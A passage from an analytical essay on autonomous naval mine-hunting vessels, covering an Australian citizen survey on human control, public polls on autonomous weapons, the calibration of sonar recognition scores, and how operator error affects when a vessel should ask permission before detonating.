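Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that seventeen people can't represent a country. They also gave participants example values from publications on AI ethics, which partly explains why the workshop produced familiar values such as accountability and trust. Recent events may also have influenced the answers, as Australia had been through severe bushfires and floods, and Russia had invaded Ukraine.

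The public never saw most of the workshop's ideas for the mine vessel. The researchers offered a human in the loop and extra sensors as options, and used batteries to represent reliability. They offered no option for marine life, transparency, testing, a dedicated authority or data erasure. They did include Australian supply, which isn't among the values listed for the mine vessel, although participants had worried about the economy in general. The researchers drafted some of the design requirements themselves. The results therefore don't show how much Australians care about marine life, because nobody could spend money on protecting it.

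### How the survey worked

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used participatory value evaluation (PVE), a survey in which citizens choose among priced options within a fixed budget and explain their choices. Economists developed PVE to assess government policies, and the Dutch government has used it to consult citizens on COVID-19 measures, transport and flood protection. This study was the first to use PVE in Australia and the first to apply it to the design of military technology.

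The study used a budget because ordinary surveys don't make people choose. Someone can rate human control, reliability and safety all as "very important" without giving anything up, and may overstate how much each one matters, which survey researchers call hypothetical bias. With a budget, a participant who wants more sonar may have to accept fewer batteries.

The survey ran from 13 March to 22 May 2023. Participants came from an online panel run by the company Dynata, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the Australian population by age, gender and education. According to the invitation, titled *Autonomous systems study*, designing the submarine would take about ten minutes and designing the drone about five.

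Participants first read a description of the default submarine, including its 99 percent threshold. They could then improve it with four sliders, each with four positions:

- Human control ran from full autonomy, through asking permission below 99 percent certainty and always asking permission, to asking permission with monitoring every hour.
- Sensitivity meant more sonar sensors.
- Self-sustainability meant a larger share of components from Australia and its allies, up to 60 percent.
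- Reliability meant more batteries.

A button next to each slider opened a short explanation with possible advantages and disadvantages. A meter showed the cost of the design, moving from green through orange to red, and participants could not submit a design while the meter was red. The budget covered at most about a quarter of everything on offer. The researchers set the prices after consulting experts on autonomous systems. Participants then explained their choices in writing.

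### What people chose

People left human control unchanged more often than any other feature, and they were less likely to raise it by more than one step than they were for any other feature.

| Slider | No increase | One step | Two or three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 31% | 61% | 7% |
| Sonar sensors | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Australian and allied parts | 24% | 51% | 25% |

The 7 percent consists of 6 percent who always required permission and 1 percent, or about 20 people, who also wanted hourly monitoring.

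Human control came last among the features, as Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues stress, but about two thirds of participants still spent part of a tight budget on it. The share of participants who bought none was only a little higher for human control than for the other features, while the share who bought a lot was much lower. Most people seem to have wanted a little human control and then preferred to spend the rest of their budget on other features.

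The most popular setting allows the vessel to detonate on its own when it is at least 99 percent sure. In total, 92 percent of participants either chose this setting or left the vessel fully autonomous, so they accepted detonations that no person had approved. Only 7 percent chose a design that meets Article 36's demand for a positive human action before each attack.

It isn't clear that the popular setting restrains the submarine. By default, the submarine presumably leaves objects below the 99 percent threshold alone. If so, moving the slider one step gave a person the chance to destroy doubtful objects that would otherwise have stayed on the seabed, and took no decision away from the submarine. Some of those objects will be mines, so this is a reasonable thing to want, but it isn't what most people would understand by "increase human control". Participants also couldn't question whether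 99 percent is a sound threshold, because no slider changed it.

When asked directly before the design tasks, 54 percent of participants supported developing autonomous systems that can detect and strike a target, and 13 percent didn't know. The paper describes the remaining third as opposed and highlights that these people later designed vessels with very different degrees of human control.

But 25 percent of all participants opposed such systems "unless they are better at detecting and striking targets than humans are". People with that view have a good reason to buy sonar. Only 8 percent were opposed even if the machines did better than people. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, similarly found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on how error-prone people believe them to be compared with human-operated weapons. So the opinions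 and the designs are less at odds than the figure of one third suggests.

### Four groups of designers

Averages can hide groups of people who want different things, so Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used latent class cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people who made similar choices. They tried models with one to six groups, and the four-group model best balanced fit to the data with simplicity.

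The table describes each group by its choices. The slider columns give the average position, from 0 (everyone left the slider at the default) to 100 (everyone moved it all the way). The last column gives the share of the group that supported autonomous systems when asked directly.

| Group | Share of participants | Human control | Sensors | Batteries | Australian and allied parts | Support for autonomy |
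|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little of everything | 69% | 27 | 40 | 30 | 43 | 55% |
| Batteries first | 15% | 8 | 38 | 69 | 28 | 65% |
| Human control first | 8% | 71 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 33% |
| No changes | 9% | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 44% |

The large group spread its money across the design features. Its average for human control was 27, a little below the first step on the slider. This fits the popularity of the option in which the vessel asks permission only when it is less than 99 percent certain.

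People who put batteries first mostly didn't choose to have a human make the decision. They also chose sensors, so they apparently preferred to make the machine work better. People who put human control first did roughly the reverse, and their average setting was close to always requiring permission. (The paper's text gives their score as 68 instead of 71.) As a group they don't seem to be pacifists, since a third of them supported autonomous weapons in principle and about six in ten would support a son or daughter joining the military.

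The 9 percent of respondents who changed nothing make support for a fully autonomous vessel look stronger than it is. The researchers suggest that these people may have had trouble with the sliders, wanted none of the options, or not taken the survey seriously. Almost all of them left human control at the default, so they account for nearly 9 of the 31 percentage points counted as choosing full autonomy. The share who chose it deliberately could be as low as 22 percent. The same correction applies to the other sliders, so human control still comes last.

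People's opinion on autonomous systems and their willingness to see a son or daughter join the military helped to predict which group they belonged to. None of the other characteristics that the researchers tested made a significant difference, including age, gender, education, region, views on military spending and how safe people felt.

### The reasons people gave

Two researchers built a list of themes from the written explanations of 300 participants, then applied it to the explanations of 700. The paper mostly uses words such as "frequently" or "some people" to describe how common a reason was, so the explanations are better evidence of how people reasoned than of how many gave each reason.

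People who wanted Australian parts wrote about jobs, Australia's isolation and distrust of allies. Several noted that an island far from its suppliers is easy to cut off. One warned that "Todays friendly might be tomorrow's enemy", and another wrote that "allies are no longer trustworthy". The slider didn't really address this distrust because it counted parts from allies together with Australian ones, so a person who moved it all the way could still have ended up with a submarine full of American components.

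Participants who chose batteries and sensors wanted the submarine to finish its job and return. One wanted "to ensure the submarine can get home", while others hoped to reuse it or keep it out of an adversary's hands. The researchers had offered batteries to represent reliability, but many participants chose them so that the submarine could be recovered. A submarine can be reliable at finding mines and still be hard to recover, so a designer who knew only that people chose batteries could misunderstand why.

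Many of these participants were willing to do without human control if the machine worked well. "I had better sensitivity and reliability, so it doesn't need personal input," one explained. This trade makes sense for missed mines, because better sonar can find them and an operator who only approves detonations can't. But better sonar can't detect a ceasefire that began after the vessel dived.

Participants also thought less could go wrong under water. One saw "Not a great risk to people given the context", since the submarine would be working deep down. That seems right for most detonations, less so when divers or cables are nearby, and wrong for the crew of a ship that later hits a mine the submarine missed.

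People who wanted some human control, but not the maximum, generally saw it as a way to catch mistakes. They mentioned malfunctions, hacking, and the limits of artificial intelligence. The researchers, by contrast, had started with the idea that human control was a value in itself. People who want an operator mainly to prevent errors may stop wanting one when the machine makes fewer errors than the operator.

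People who moved the slider all the way used the strongest language. Some feared that autonomous systems would get out of control or take over the world, and one wrote that they "100% disagree with full automation". Better test results would probably not change these people's minds.

### The bomb-dropping drone

In the other task, the same participants designed a flying drone that drops bombs. By default, it chose and struck targets on its own, and it had hit the intended target in 98 percent of cases. Participants could add any of seven features, as long as they stayed within the budget.

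The most popular feature was video recording of the bombings, which 40 percent of people chose, followed by an emergency communication system (39 percent), extra battery power (32 percent), human-assisted decision making (28 percent) and a geographical restriction (26 percent). Eighteen percent chose a clasp that would let the bomber spread seeds, and only 10 percent chose drones that work together in swarms.

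Among Australians, 28 percent chose to require human control of bombing by the drone, and about 68 percent chose to require it for mine clearance by the submarine. Most of the 68 percent required permission only when certainty was below 99 percent. Just 7 percent always required permission on the submarine, and by that measure Australians wanted more human control of bombing than of mine clearance. The drone offered human control as a single yes-or-no option, while the submarine had a slider, and the competing features were also different. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues accept that they can't tell which of these differences caused the different choices.

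A person's choice for one machine was a poor predictor of their choice for the other. Of those who left the submarine fully autonomous, 23 percent chose human-assisted decisions for the drone, compared with about 30 percent of everyone else, as implied by the overall figure of 28 percent.

In their written reasons, participants often said that human control mattered more for the drone, because it would carry bombs over places where people live, and "you must have a human in the loop". One wanted to be sure that the target wasn't "a party boat or something". They gave the submarine more freedom because they expected it to meet fewer people. This reasoning fits the argument for treating minehunters more leniently than weapons aimed at people.

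The study's evidence about verifiability also comes from the drone task. The researchers had offered video recordings for accountability, but participants talked more about establishing whether the drone had hit the right target, who was right in a dispute, and how to improve the next version. Some did mention war crimes. Participants couldn't buy a recording system for the submarine, so the study doesn't show how Australians would rank one against sonar or batteries. They would probably see some use for it, since there are no witnesses when a minehunter makes a mistake.

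Participants understood the emergency communication system in at least two ways. Some thought of bushfires and remote areas without phone reception, while another called it essential in case of "friendly fire". A designer who saw only the 39 percent figure wouldn't know whether to build a relay for stranded residents or a way to warn off the drone.

### Prices, defaults and options

The budget makes the study more realistic than a list of things to rate from one to seven, but it also limits what the choices show about people's values. Participants were deciding which improvement to add to a vessel that already had some batteries, some sonar and a 99 percent threshold, rather than choosing between a reliable vessel and a controllable one. Someone who cares most about human control could still buy batteries if they think the default vessel has enough human control and too little power. The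 paper's claim that the task revealed people's "hierarchy of values" is therefore too strong.

The starting point also matters, because people often stay close to whatever default they are given. In this survey the submarine was autonomous by default, and participants had to pay to add a human decision. Navies today mostly start with operators who approve the destruction of each mine, so in practice they are deciding whether to remove the operator. If the submarine had asked permission by default, and participants could have saved money by removing that requirement, it's hard to believe that only 7 percent would have kept it.

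Prices probably explain part of the result too. The four sliders had twelve steps in total, and the group averages imply that the typical participant took nearly four. The budget was supposed to cover only a quarter of the options, which suggests that the early steps cost less than the later ones. If so, some people may have settled for asking permission below 99 percent certainty because it was cheap. Since the prices were fixed, the study can't separate that explanation from a real preference for the setting. Researchers could have done so by varying the prices between participants.

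Participants spent no real money. In a real defence budget, the vessel would also have to compete with other spending and might not be funded. Australia was acquiring autonomous mine countermeasure and survey systems under Project SEA 1905 until competing funding pressures led to its cancellation, according to The Forge, an Australian defence publication.

The sliders also presented the features as independent, although they affect one another at sea. A submarine that must report every hour needs a way to communicate, and may have to interrupt its search and use battery power to do so. Participants could choose monitoring without seeing its effect on the vessel's endurance. Some participants thought the exercise was too technical for the public. "Do not ask every day average people such technical and calculated questions," one wrote. Others enjoyed it, and one liked the idea of compromise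 because "Noone ever wants to discuss" it.

The sample was large and roughly matched the population on age, gender and education, but the format was unsuitable for many blind people, and the researchers tried without success to discuss the design with groups such as neurodiverse and Indigenous people. The survey ran a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when drones were constantly in the news, and a few participants mentioned Russia or China in their answers. The war could have made autonomous weapons look either necessary or frightening, so it's hard to say which way it pushed the results.

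Participants mentioned Australia's remoteness so often that their demand for domestic parts may not carry over to countries such as Belgium, which already shares a minehunter design with its neighbour. The researchers recommend repeating the study in countries allied with Australia.

### Surveys without a budget

People want much more human control when pollsters don't present it as a trade-off. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 American adults in February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Seventy-nine percent wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Only 21 percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent favoured research without deployment.

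At the time of the survey, the Pentagon was in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. This may have affected the answers, although more than half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

The dispute was ongoing in March, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, commissioned another poll of 2,200 adults. In Morning Consult's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), 43 percent definitely and 23 percent probably wanted the military to adopt safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The question combined the two, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly about surveillance. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in October that eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, but that poll was about AI in general.

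Opposition to autonomous weapons was already widespread before the Australian study. In a December 2018 Ipsos poll across 26 countries, 61 percent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22 percent supported them (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, paid for the poll.

Answers to such questions can shift a lot when the wording changes. Gallup found that 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it, but support rose to 53 percent when the question supposed that other countries had developed them first. Attitudes also depend on the kind of task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of attitudes to AI, found that people tend to be more sceptical when AI seems to replace human judgement than when it adds to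 what people can do.

The most detailed recent comparison is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, not including Australia, in January 2026. It asked about six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89.

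Support fell as the machines became more autonomous, and fell most sharply when they also used lethal force. The best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, but it predicted lower support for the autonomous system that destroys enemy units.

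These results make the Australian choices less surprising. A minehunter works autonomously and uses explosives, but it isn't meant to kill anyone, so it falls between the uses that Jungherr and colleagues tested. Someone could insist on a human decision before any use of lethal force, as 79 percent of Americans did, and still let a submarine blow up a mine unsupervised.

It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between the 79 percent figure and the 7 percent of Australians who always required permission to the budget, because the two surveys also differed in country, year, machine and wording. None of the poll questions above was about mines. Researchers could measure the budget's effect by showing the same submarine to two random halves of a sample and giving only one half a price list.

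## When should the vessel ask a person before it detonates?

The submarine in the Australian study had a fixed threshold of 99 percent for acting alone. That threshold makes sense only if a score of 99 percent corresponds to a 99 percent chance of a mine, and if a wrong detonation is about a hundred times as bad as a request for permission. How well people answer such requests also matters. In a 2025 experiment, trained military sonar operators wrongly accepted or rejected the software's suggestions about a quarter of the time.

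### From echoes to a score

Automatic target recognition starts with an image made from sound. Many search vehicles carry synthetic aperture sonar, which combines the echoes of many pulses along the vehicle's track so that a short antenna performs like a much longer one. The images show details a few centimetres across. An object on the seabed usually reflects sound, which appears as a bright patch, and blocks sound from the area behind it, which appears as a dark shadow.

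*Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) describes a typical way to process such images. A simple detector scans the seabed image for spots that reflect a lot of energy and cuts out a small patch around each one. The software resizes the patch to 256 by 256 pixels and rescales its brightness to run from 0 at the darkest point to 255 at the brightest. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, then turns the pixels into a single score between 0 and 1. This score determines whether the software flags the patch.

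Training sets the network's adjustable numbers. Engineers supply thousands of patches labelled "target" or "non-target", and an optimisation program changes the numbers a little after each batch to bring the scores closer to the labels. This procedure gives the network no information about how common mines are in the lane that a navy wants to clear next month.

The system can also miss a mine before the network scores it. If sand covers most of the mine and its echo is weak, the first detector may pass over it, and the network then never processes that spot.

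### When a score is a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, 99 percent of the contacts that score 0.99 should be mines.

Recognition networks often fail this test. Moore and colleagues trained theirs with focal loss, which keeps easy examples such as plain sand from dominating the training. They acknowledge that this leaves the scores poorly calibrated, so they searched for the threshold that gave the best results instead of using the usual 0.5. The detector that *SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026) tested on a new collection of sonar images had a best threshold of 0.182. A contact that scored 0.2 therefore counted as a target, although a 20 percent chance that it was a mine would not be enough reason to blow it up.

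Poor calibration does a lot of harm when the vessel detonates an explosive charge because a contact scored 0.99, but little when an operator works through a list of contacts from the highest score to the lowest, because then only the order matters.

A navy can correct the scores if divers or cameras have identified enough contacts. It groups those contacts by score and counts the mines in each group. If only 90 percent of the contacts scoring 0.99 are mines, the navy should read 0.99 as 90 percent. A common shortcut, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen to make its confidence fit those identifications. Neither correction changes which contacts rank highest, so the vessel won't find any more mines.

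A navy would need to test the software on about 300 confirmed contacts above the threshold, with no false alarms among them, before it could be reasonably sure that the error rate was below 1 percent. Software that is wrong once in a hundred times still has a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 299 contacts. The navy would need about 3,000 contacts to be equally sure that the error rate was below 0.1 percent.

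Public research on mines works with much less data. In *Mine-JEPA*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 1,170 side-scan sonar images and tested it on 86 patches. It found about 91 percent of the mine-like contacts, compared with 88 percent for a general image model trained on 1.7 billion pictures. That is impressive for so little data, but 86 patches are too few to support a 99 percent claim, and the training and test patches came from the same data set.

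When the network in the same experiment had to sort patches into mine-like contacts, other objects and bare seabed, it did worst on the other objects, with an F1 score of 0.73. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets that the software finds; 1 is perfect.) A permission rule depends mostly on telling mines from objects such as oil drums, which is harder than telling them from sand.

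### Ten mines among a thousand objects

In a lane like the one in the earlier example, with 1,000 objects, 10 of them mines, better software might still flag 90 percent of the mines but only 1 percent of the other objects. It would then flag 9 mines and about 10 other objects, so a flagged object would be a mine about 47 percent of the time.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this software as 99 percent accurate on harmless objects. A commander who took that to mean that 99 percent of flagged objects are mines would destroy more rocks than mines.

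The gap comes from the base rate, the share of scored objects that are mines. A mine is 90 times as likely as another object to trigger a flag (90 percent against 1 percent), so a flag multiplies the odds of a mine by 90. Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 90 to 99, slightly less than even. In a test set where half the objects were mines, the same flag would raise the odds from even to 90 to 1, or 98.9 percent. So when the software reports 99 percent, it could be almost perfectly calibrated in the laboratory but right slightly less than half the time in the lane, even with the same sonar, seabed and mines.

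For 99 percent of its flags in this lane to be correct while it still finds 90 percent of the mines, the software could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless objects.

Moore and colleagues reduced the number of harmless patches in their test data, leaving about 7 targets for every 30 other objects. The top F1 score among their networks was 92 percent. If a network with that score found 92 percent of the targets and 92 percent of its flags were correct, it flagged just under 2 percent of the harmless patches. The separate set used to monitor training had one target for every 159 other patches, which is presumably closer to what a vessel meets at sea. At that ratio, with the same error rates, fewer than one flag in four would be a target.

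A navy therefore has to estimate how many mines to expect before it can turn a score into a probability. Intelligence about where an enemy laid mines helps, as does what earlier missions found in the same water. A vessel left on its factory setting assumes that mines are as common as they were in the test data.

The software didn't flag the tenth mine, so it isn't among the 19 contacts. The table compares three permission rules for this lane, assuming that the operator never makes a mistake, that 5 of the 19 contacts have a calibrated probability above 99 percent of being mines, and that all 5 are mines.

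| Permission rule | Requests to the operator | Harmless objects destroyed | Mines left in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask below 99 percent | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Never ask | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The last column is the same under every rule because no operator is asked about a missed mine. A navy can find missed mines by lowering the threshold for flagging, searching again from another angle or with another sensor, or having people look through the raw sonar images. All of these take more work than changing a permission setting, and a few mines may remain even after repeated passes.

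### New seabeds and unfamiliar objects

Calibration can also fail when the vessel moves to a different kind of seabed. A network trained on flat sand in the North Sea may produce quite different scores on coral or rock, and engineers can't photograph every seabed in advance.

Moore and colleagues studied this problem using 500,000 sonar patches from three regions with different water and seabed conditions, training each network on two regions and testing it on the third. The best networks reached F1 scores of 90 to 92 percent, while two small networks from earlier research scored about 70 percent. Larger versions of a design usually beat smaller ones, but the largest network of all scored only 81 percent. Training first on ordinary photographs improved every design they tried. But the researchers chose the networks' settings by their average results on the test regions, and picked each threshold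 using the correct labels. A navy won't have those labels for a new region, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

Detection accuracy varies as much with the object as with the seabed. Zhang's collection contains more than 10,000 images of shapes such as spheres, cones and cylinders. With a 240 kHz sonar, the detector's average precision (a summary of accuracy across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect) was 0.98 for one kind of cone and 0.42 for spheres, which have blurred shadows and sink easily into rippled sand. With a 450 kHz sonar, it was 0.87 for ordinary cylinders but 0.36 for cylinders made of materials such as metal, which ring when sound hits them. The detector mistook 52 percent of these ringing cylinders for background, though Zhang had only 39 examples, so the exact figure is uncertain. A single accuracy figure for "mines" would hide these large differences, and an enemy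 could choose to lay shapes that the detector often misses.

The same confidence score can mean different things in different data. In *Expect the unexpected*, Guerneve and Mignotte, who work for the sonar recognition software company SeeByte, tested a detector of man-made objects that they had trained largely on simulated images. At a confidence of 0.17, it found a larger share of the objects in simulated images than in real ones. When they trained the same network on mines alone, it detected about 30 percent fewer of the assorted man-made objects in real images than the general version did. But the general version raised false alarms on angular rocks and on a dredging mark. The mine-only version might therefore miss a home-made mine in an odd casing, and the general version would raise many false alarms on a rocky seabed.

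Simulated sonar images are a poor substitute for real ones in training, though people are drawn to them because real mines are scarce in sonar archives. *Synth-SONAR* (2024) compares six networks on real sonar images. The networks classified 90 to 96 percent correctly after training on real images, and 29 to 79 percent after training on synthetic ones. Adding synthetic images to the real ones made little difference for most of the networks.

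Training on unlabelled sonar images could eventually make the move to a new seabed much easier. *BenthicDINO* (2026) trained a network on unlabelled images that contained no man-made structures. The network then outlined shipwrecks in a freshwater lake, recorded with a different sonar, better than published models trained on labelled images of that lake. A shipwreck is far larger than a mine, though, and tracing its outline is easier than deciding whether a metre-long object is a mine or a boulder.

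Gerg and Monga (2022), in *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, altered sonar images in ways that happen at sea, for example by adding common imaging errors or putting familiar targets on unfamiliar backgrounds. The deep networks they tested misclassified images that human operators found trivial to interpret. For sonar, this supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument for keeping a person as a fail-safe.

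Engineers can also let the software abstain. A network with two labels has to score every patch, and it may give a high score to something that was never in its training data. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) ran the same image through a network many times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and treated the prediction as unreliable if the answers disagreed. The method identified unreliable predictions on noisy and deliberately altered images, but these were simulated pictures of landmines on the ground, so it still needs a test with sonar. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) reviews related methods that compare a new image with the training data and report when it is unlike anything in that data. In *A Perceptual Metric Prior on Deep Latent Space*,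 Gerg and Cotner (2023) instead changed the training to make sonar classification more robust on unfamiliar images.

When a minehunter abstains from classifying a contact, it should ask a person or take a second look, whatever the score. A score of 0.995 doesn't justify 99.5 percent confidence if the contact resembles nothing in the test record.

### The price of asking

Suppose the probability, *p*, is sound. Let *A* be the loss from asking, which includes the operator's time, the vessel's wait or its trip to a place where it can communicate, and the extra time the lane stays closed. Let *F* be the loss from detonating something that isn't a mine. Assume for now that the person who answers is always right.

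If the vessel asks, it costs *A*, and no wrong detonation follows. If the vessel acts alone, it saves *A* but is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. (The charge used on a real mine doesn't matter here, because the navy spends it either way.) Acting alone is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *A*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *A*/*F*.

A 99 percent threshold is therefore right when a wrong detonation is 100 times as bad as asking a person. The threshold falls to 90 percent if a wrong detonation is only 10 times as bad, and rises to 99.9 percent if it is 1,000 times as bad.

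In an invented example, asking costs $500, and destroying a rock wastes a charge and a trip worth $50,000. The vessel should then detonate without asking only if it is at least 99 percent sure that the contact is a mine. Near a power cable, if one in every hundred harmless contacts lies against the cable and a repair costs $10 million, the average cost of a mistake rises to $150,000 and the threshold to 99.7 percent. If the vessel also has a good link there, so that asking costs only $50, the threshold is 99.97 percent, and in practice the vessel should ask about nearly everything.

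A single threshold for a whole mission is therefore crude. A vessel could instead carry a chart of thresholds, low over open sand and high around cables and wrecks. Some harms, such as destroying a war grave, can't sensibly be quantified, and where they are possible a navy can forbid detonation without a person's approval. People who believe on principle that a human should make every decision to detonate will reject the calculation altogether, because it treats approval only as a way to catch errors.

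The formula covers when to act alone, but a vessel can also leave an object where it is. If leaving a mine in place costs *M*, then doing nothing about a contact costs *pM* on average, and asking is worth it whenever *p* is greater than *A*/*M*. This lower limit is tiny for a mine that could cripple a tanker, because *M* is so large. If *M* is 10,000 times *A*, the vessel should ask about anything with more than a 0.01 percent chance of being a mine. Operators couldn't keep up with that many requests, and as the queue grew, the real cost of asking would rise, raising the limit to a more reasonable level.

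Asking a person about a contact with a 60 percent chance of being a mine is far more useful than asking about one at 99.5 percent, because the 60 percent contact is too risky to leave and too doubtful to detonate without a person looking at it. By this reckoning, the worst feature of the default submarine in the Australian study is that it presumably ignored every contact below 99 percent. The questions that the most popular setting added about such contacts were worth asking.

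### How well do people answer?

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel on finding targets in sonar images of the seabed. All had formal training in the task. They scrolled through sets of images in which the researchers had hidden pictures of targets, including five of the main type in each set. In some sessions, software circled possible targets of that type, and the operators clicked "accept" or "reject" for each circle, which is close to how they would answer a permission request. The software missed some targets and circled some things that weren't targets, at rates similar to those of systems already in service.

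The circles didn't help. Rested operators found 79 percent of the main targets both with and without the software, and they were no faster with it. They trusted the software too little in some cases and too much in others, rejecting 22 percent of the correct circles and accepting 27 percent of the false ones.

Each operator stayed awake for about 24 hours and repeated the task through the night. Their accuracy didn't fall, although practice may have helped. They did get worse at judging their own accuracy. By the last session they were more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections hadn't changed. Navies use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to a contact next, so a "yes, certain" from a tired operator gives the commander less information than the same answer from a rested one.

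Novices didn't gain from the software either. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people at a Canadian university to look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. After some practice, the participants were right 84 percent of the time on their own. With software that was right 83 percent of the time, they scored 81 or 82 percent, depending on the software's setting.

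If a person and a program are each right about 84 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the person could reach about 90 percent by giving the program's flags the proper weight. The participants evidently didn't know how much weight to give them.

Knocton and colleagues also tested whether telling people about the software's errors helps. In one setting the software raised false alarms on 24 percent of the empty images and missed few mines, and in the other it raised them on 12 percent and missed more. Participants who didn't know the setting said "mine" more often when the software raised more alarms. Those who knew it applied a more consistent standard for saying "mine" and trusted the software more, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. Disclosure seems worthwhile, since it takes only a sentence in a briefing, but it shouldn't be relied on alone.

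Neither experiment gave operators a probability for each contact or explained why the software had marked it. Smith and colleagues think the lack of explanation made the circles harder to interpret. A heat map over the image or a note reading "shadow length matches type B" might help an operator notice when the software has marked a contact for a bad reason. It might also make a wrong suggestion seem better supported than it is. Only an experiment with sonar operators could show which effect is larger.

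A navy also can't judge whether the software is useful just by asking its operators. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* shows that some search tasks require a much more reliable aid than others before the aid improves performance. Those task differences affected people's performance much more than they affected the trust and workload people reported, so operators may not notice when an aid is making them worse.

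Even the standard for judging whether an answer is right can be uncertain. *Decision Support with Belief Functions Theory for Seabed Characterization* (2008) compares two sonar experts who marked up the same seabed image. They differed in what they thought it showed and how sure they were.

### A rule for people who make mistakes

These results undermine the assumption that the person never errs. Let *e* be the chance that the operator approves the destruction of a harmless object, and *r* the chance that they refuse to destroy a real mine. Let *R* be the cost of that refusal. Asking now costs *A* + (1 − *p*)*eF* + *prR*, and the vessel should act alone when

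*p* > [(1 − *e*)*F* − *A*] / [(1 − *e*)*F* + *rR*].

With a perfect operator, *e* and *r* are zero and the formula shrinks back to 1 − *A*/*F*.

The rates that Smith and colleagues measured show roughly how large the correction is. The table uses 27 percent for *e* and 22 percent for *r*, and assumes that a wrong detonation is 100 times as bad as asking. Under that assumption, the threshold would be 99 percent if the operator were perfect.

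| What a wrong refusal leads to | Cost, compared with asking | Vessel should act alone above |
|---|---|---|
| A second look at the object | 10 times | 96 percent |
| A long delay | 100 times | 76 percent |
| A mine left in the lane | 1,000 times | 25 percent |

Nearly all the effect of operators' mistakes on the threshold comes from wrongly refusing real mines, because most of the objects that a vessel asks about at high probabilities are mines. If operators wrongly approved 27 percent of false targets but never refused a real mine, the threshold would fall only from 99 to 98.6 percent.

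This doesn't justify letting a vessel detonate anything with a 25 percent chance of being a mine. Operators with a sharp camera image would surely do better than people scrolling through sonar data, and navies can change what happens when an operator refuses a detonation. An operator who can only say yes or no will sometimes strike a real mine off the list. If "no" sends a vehicle back to look from another side, the same mistake causes a delay of about an hour, and the threshold goes back up to 96 percent. The options operators have may matter more than whether the threshold is 95 or 99 percent.

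In the lane with ten mines, a vessel that never asked for approval would destroy nine mines and about ten harmless objects. If its operators made mistakes as often as those in the experiment, a vessel that always asked would destroy seven mines and about three harmless objects. Requiring approval would spare about seven rocks, drums or wrecks but leave three mines in the lane instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the harmless objects are and whether anyone returns to the contacts that operators refused to let the vessel destroy.

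### Judgement or formality

If the operator would approve every request, *e* is 1 and *r* is 0 in the formula, so asking incurs *A* without preventing any detonations.

An operator is most likely to start approving requests out of habit when the software is most confident. If the software is calibrated and asks about contacts it rates as 99 percent likely to be mines, the operator will see about 99 real mines for each false target. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people who search for rare things tend to give up too early, and false targets would be rare here. Operators also get less practice at refusing as the software improves.

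The value of asking also depends on what the operator can see. An operator who sees only the sonar patch that the software scored, along with its score, can add little if the object is a boulder shaped like a mine, because both will mistake it for one. The operator can add much more if the image is smeared or the background is new, since Gerg and Monga found that people easily spot the software's failures in those conditions. An operator adds most with evidence the software never had, such as a close camera image or the knowledge that a diver is still in the water.

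This suggests sending people the contacts they can judge better than software can. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* (2019) describes a test of this idea on sonar images from mine countermeasures exercises off the Belgian coast. The researchers mapped how difficult recognition was on each part of the seabed and used the map to divide the images between expert operators and software. *On human perception and automatic target recognition strategies* compares several such divisions of labour using data from a mine-search exercise at sea, and measures how recognition improves with human effort. Its strategies would fit into existing systems at little cost. A vessel could likewise ask for permission more often over rocks and ripples than over flat sand, even when the software scores the contacts equally.

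A navy can find out which kind of approval it has by adding known rocks and drums to the queue, with high scores, and counting how many the operators approve. A record of operators approving every request is weak evidence, because the software may have been right each time. The planted objects measure *e* directly, under the real workload and at any hour. Planting known mines with middling scores measures *r*. If the operators approve most of the planted rocks, the navy should give them better images and more time, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

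## How can people supervise and stop a vessel under water?

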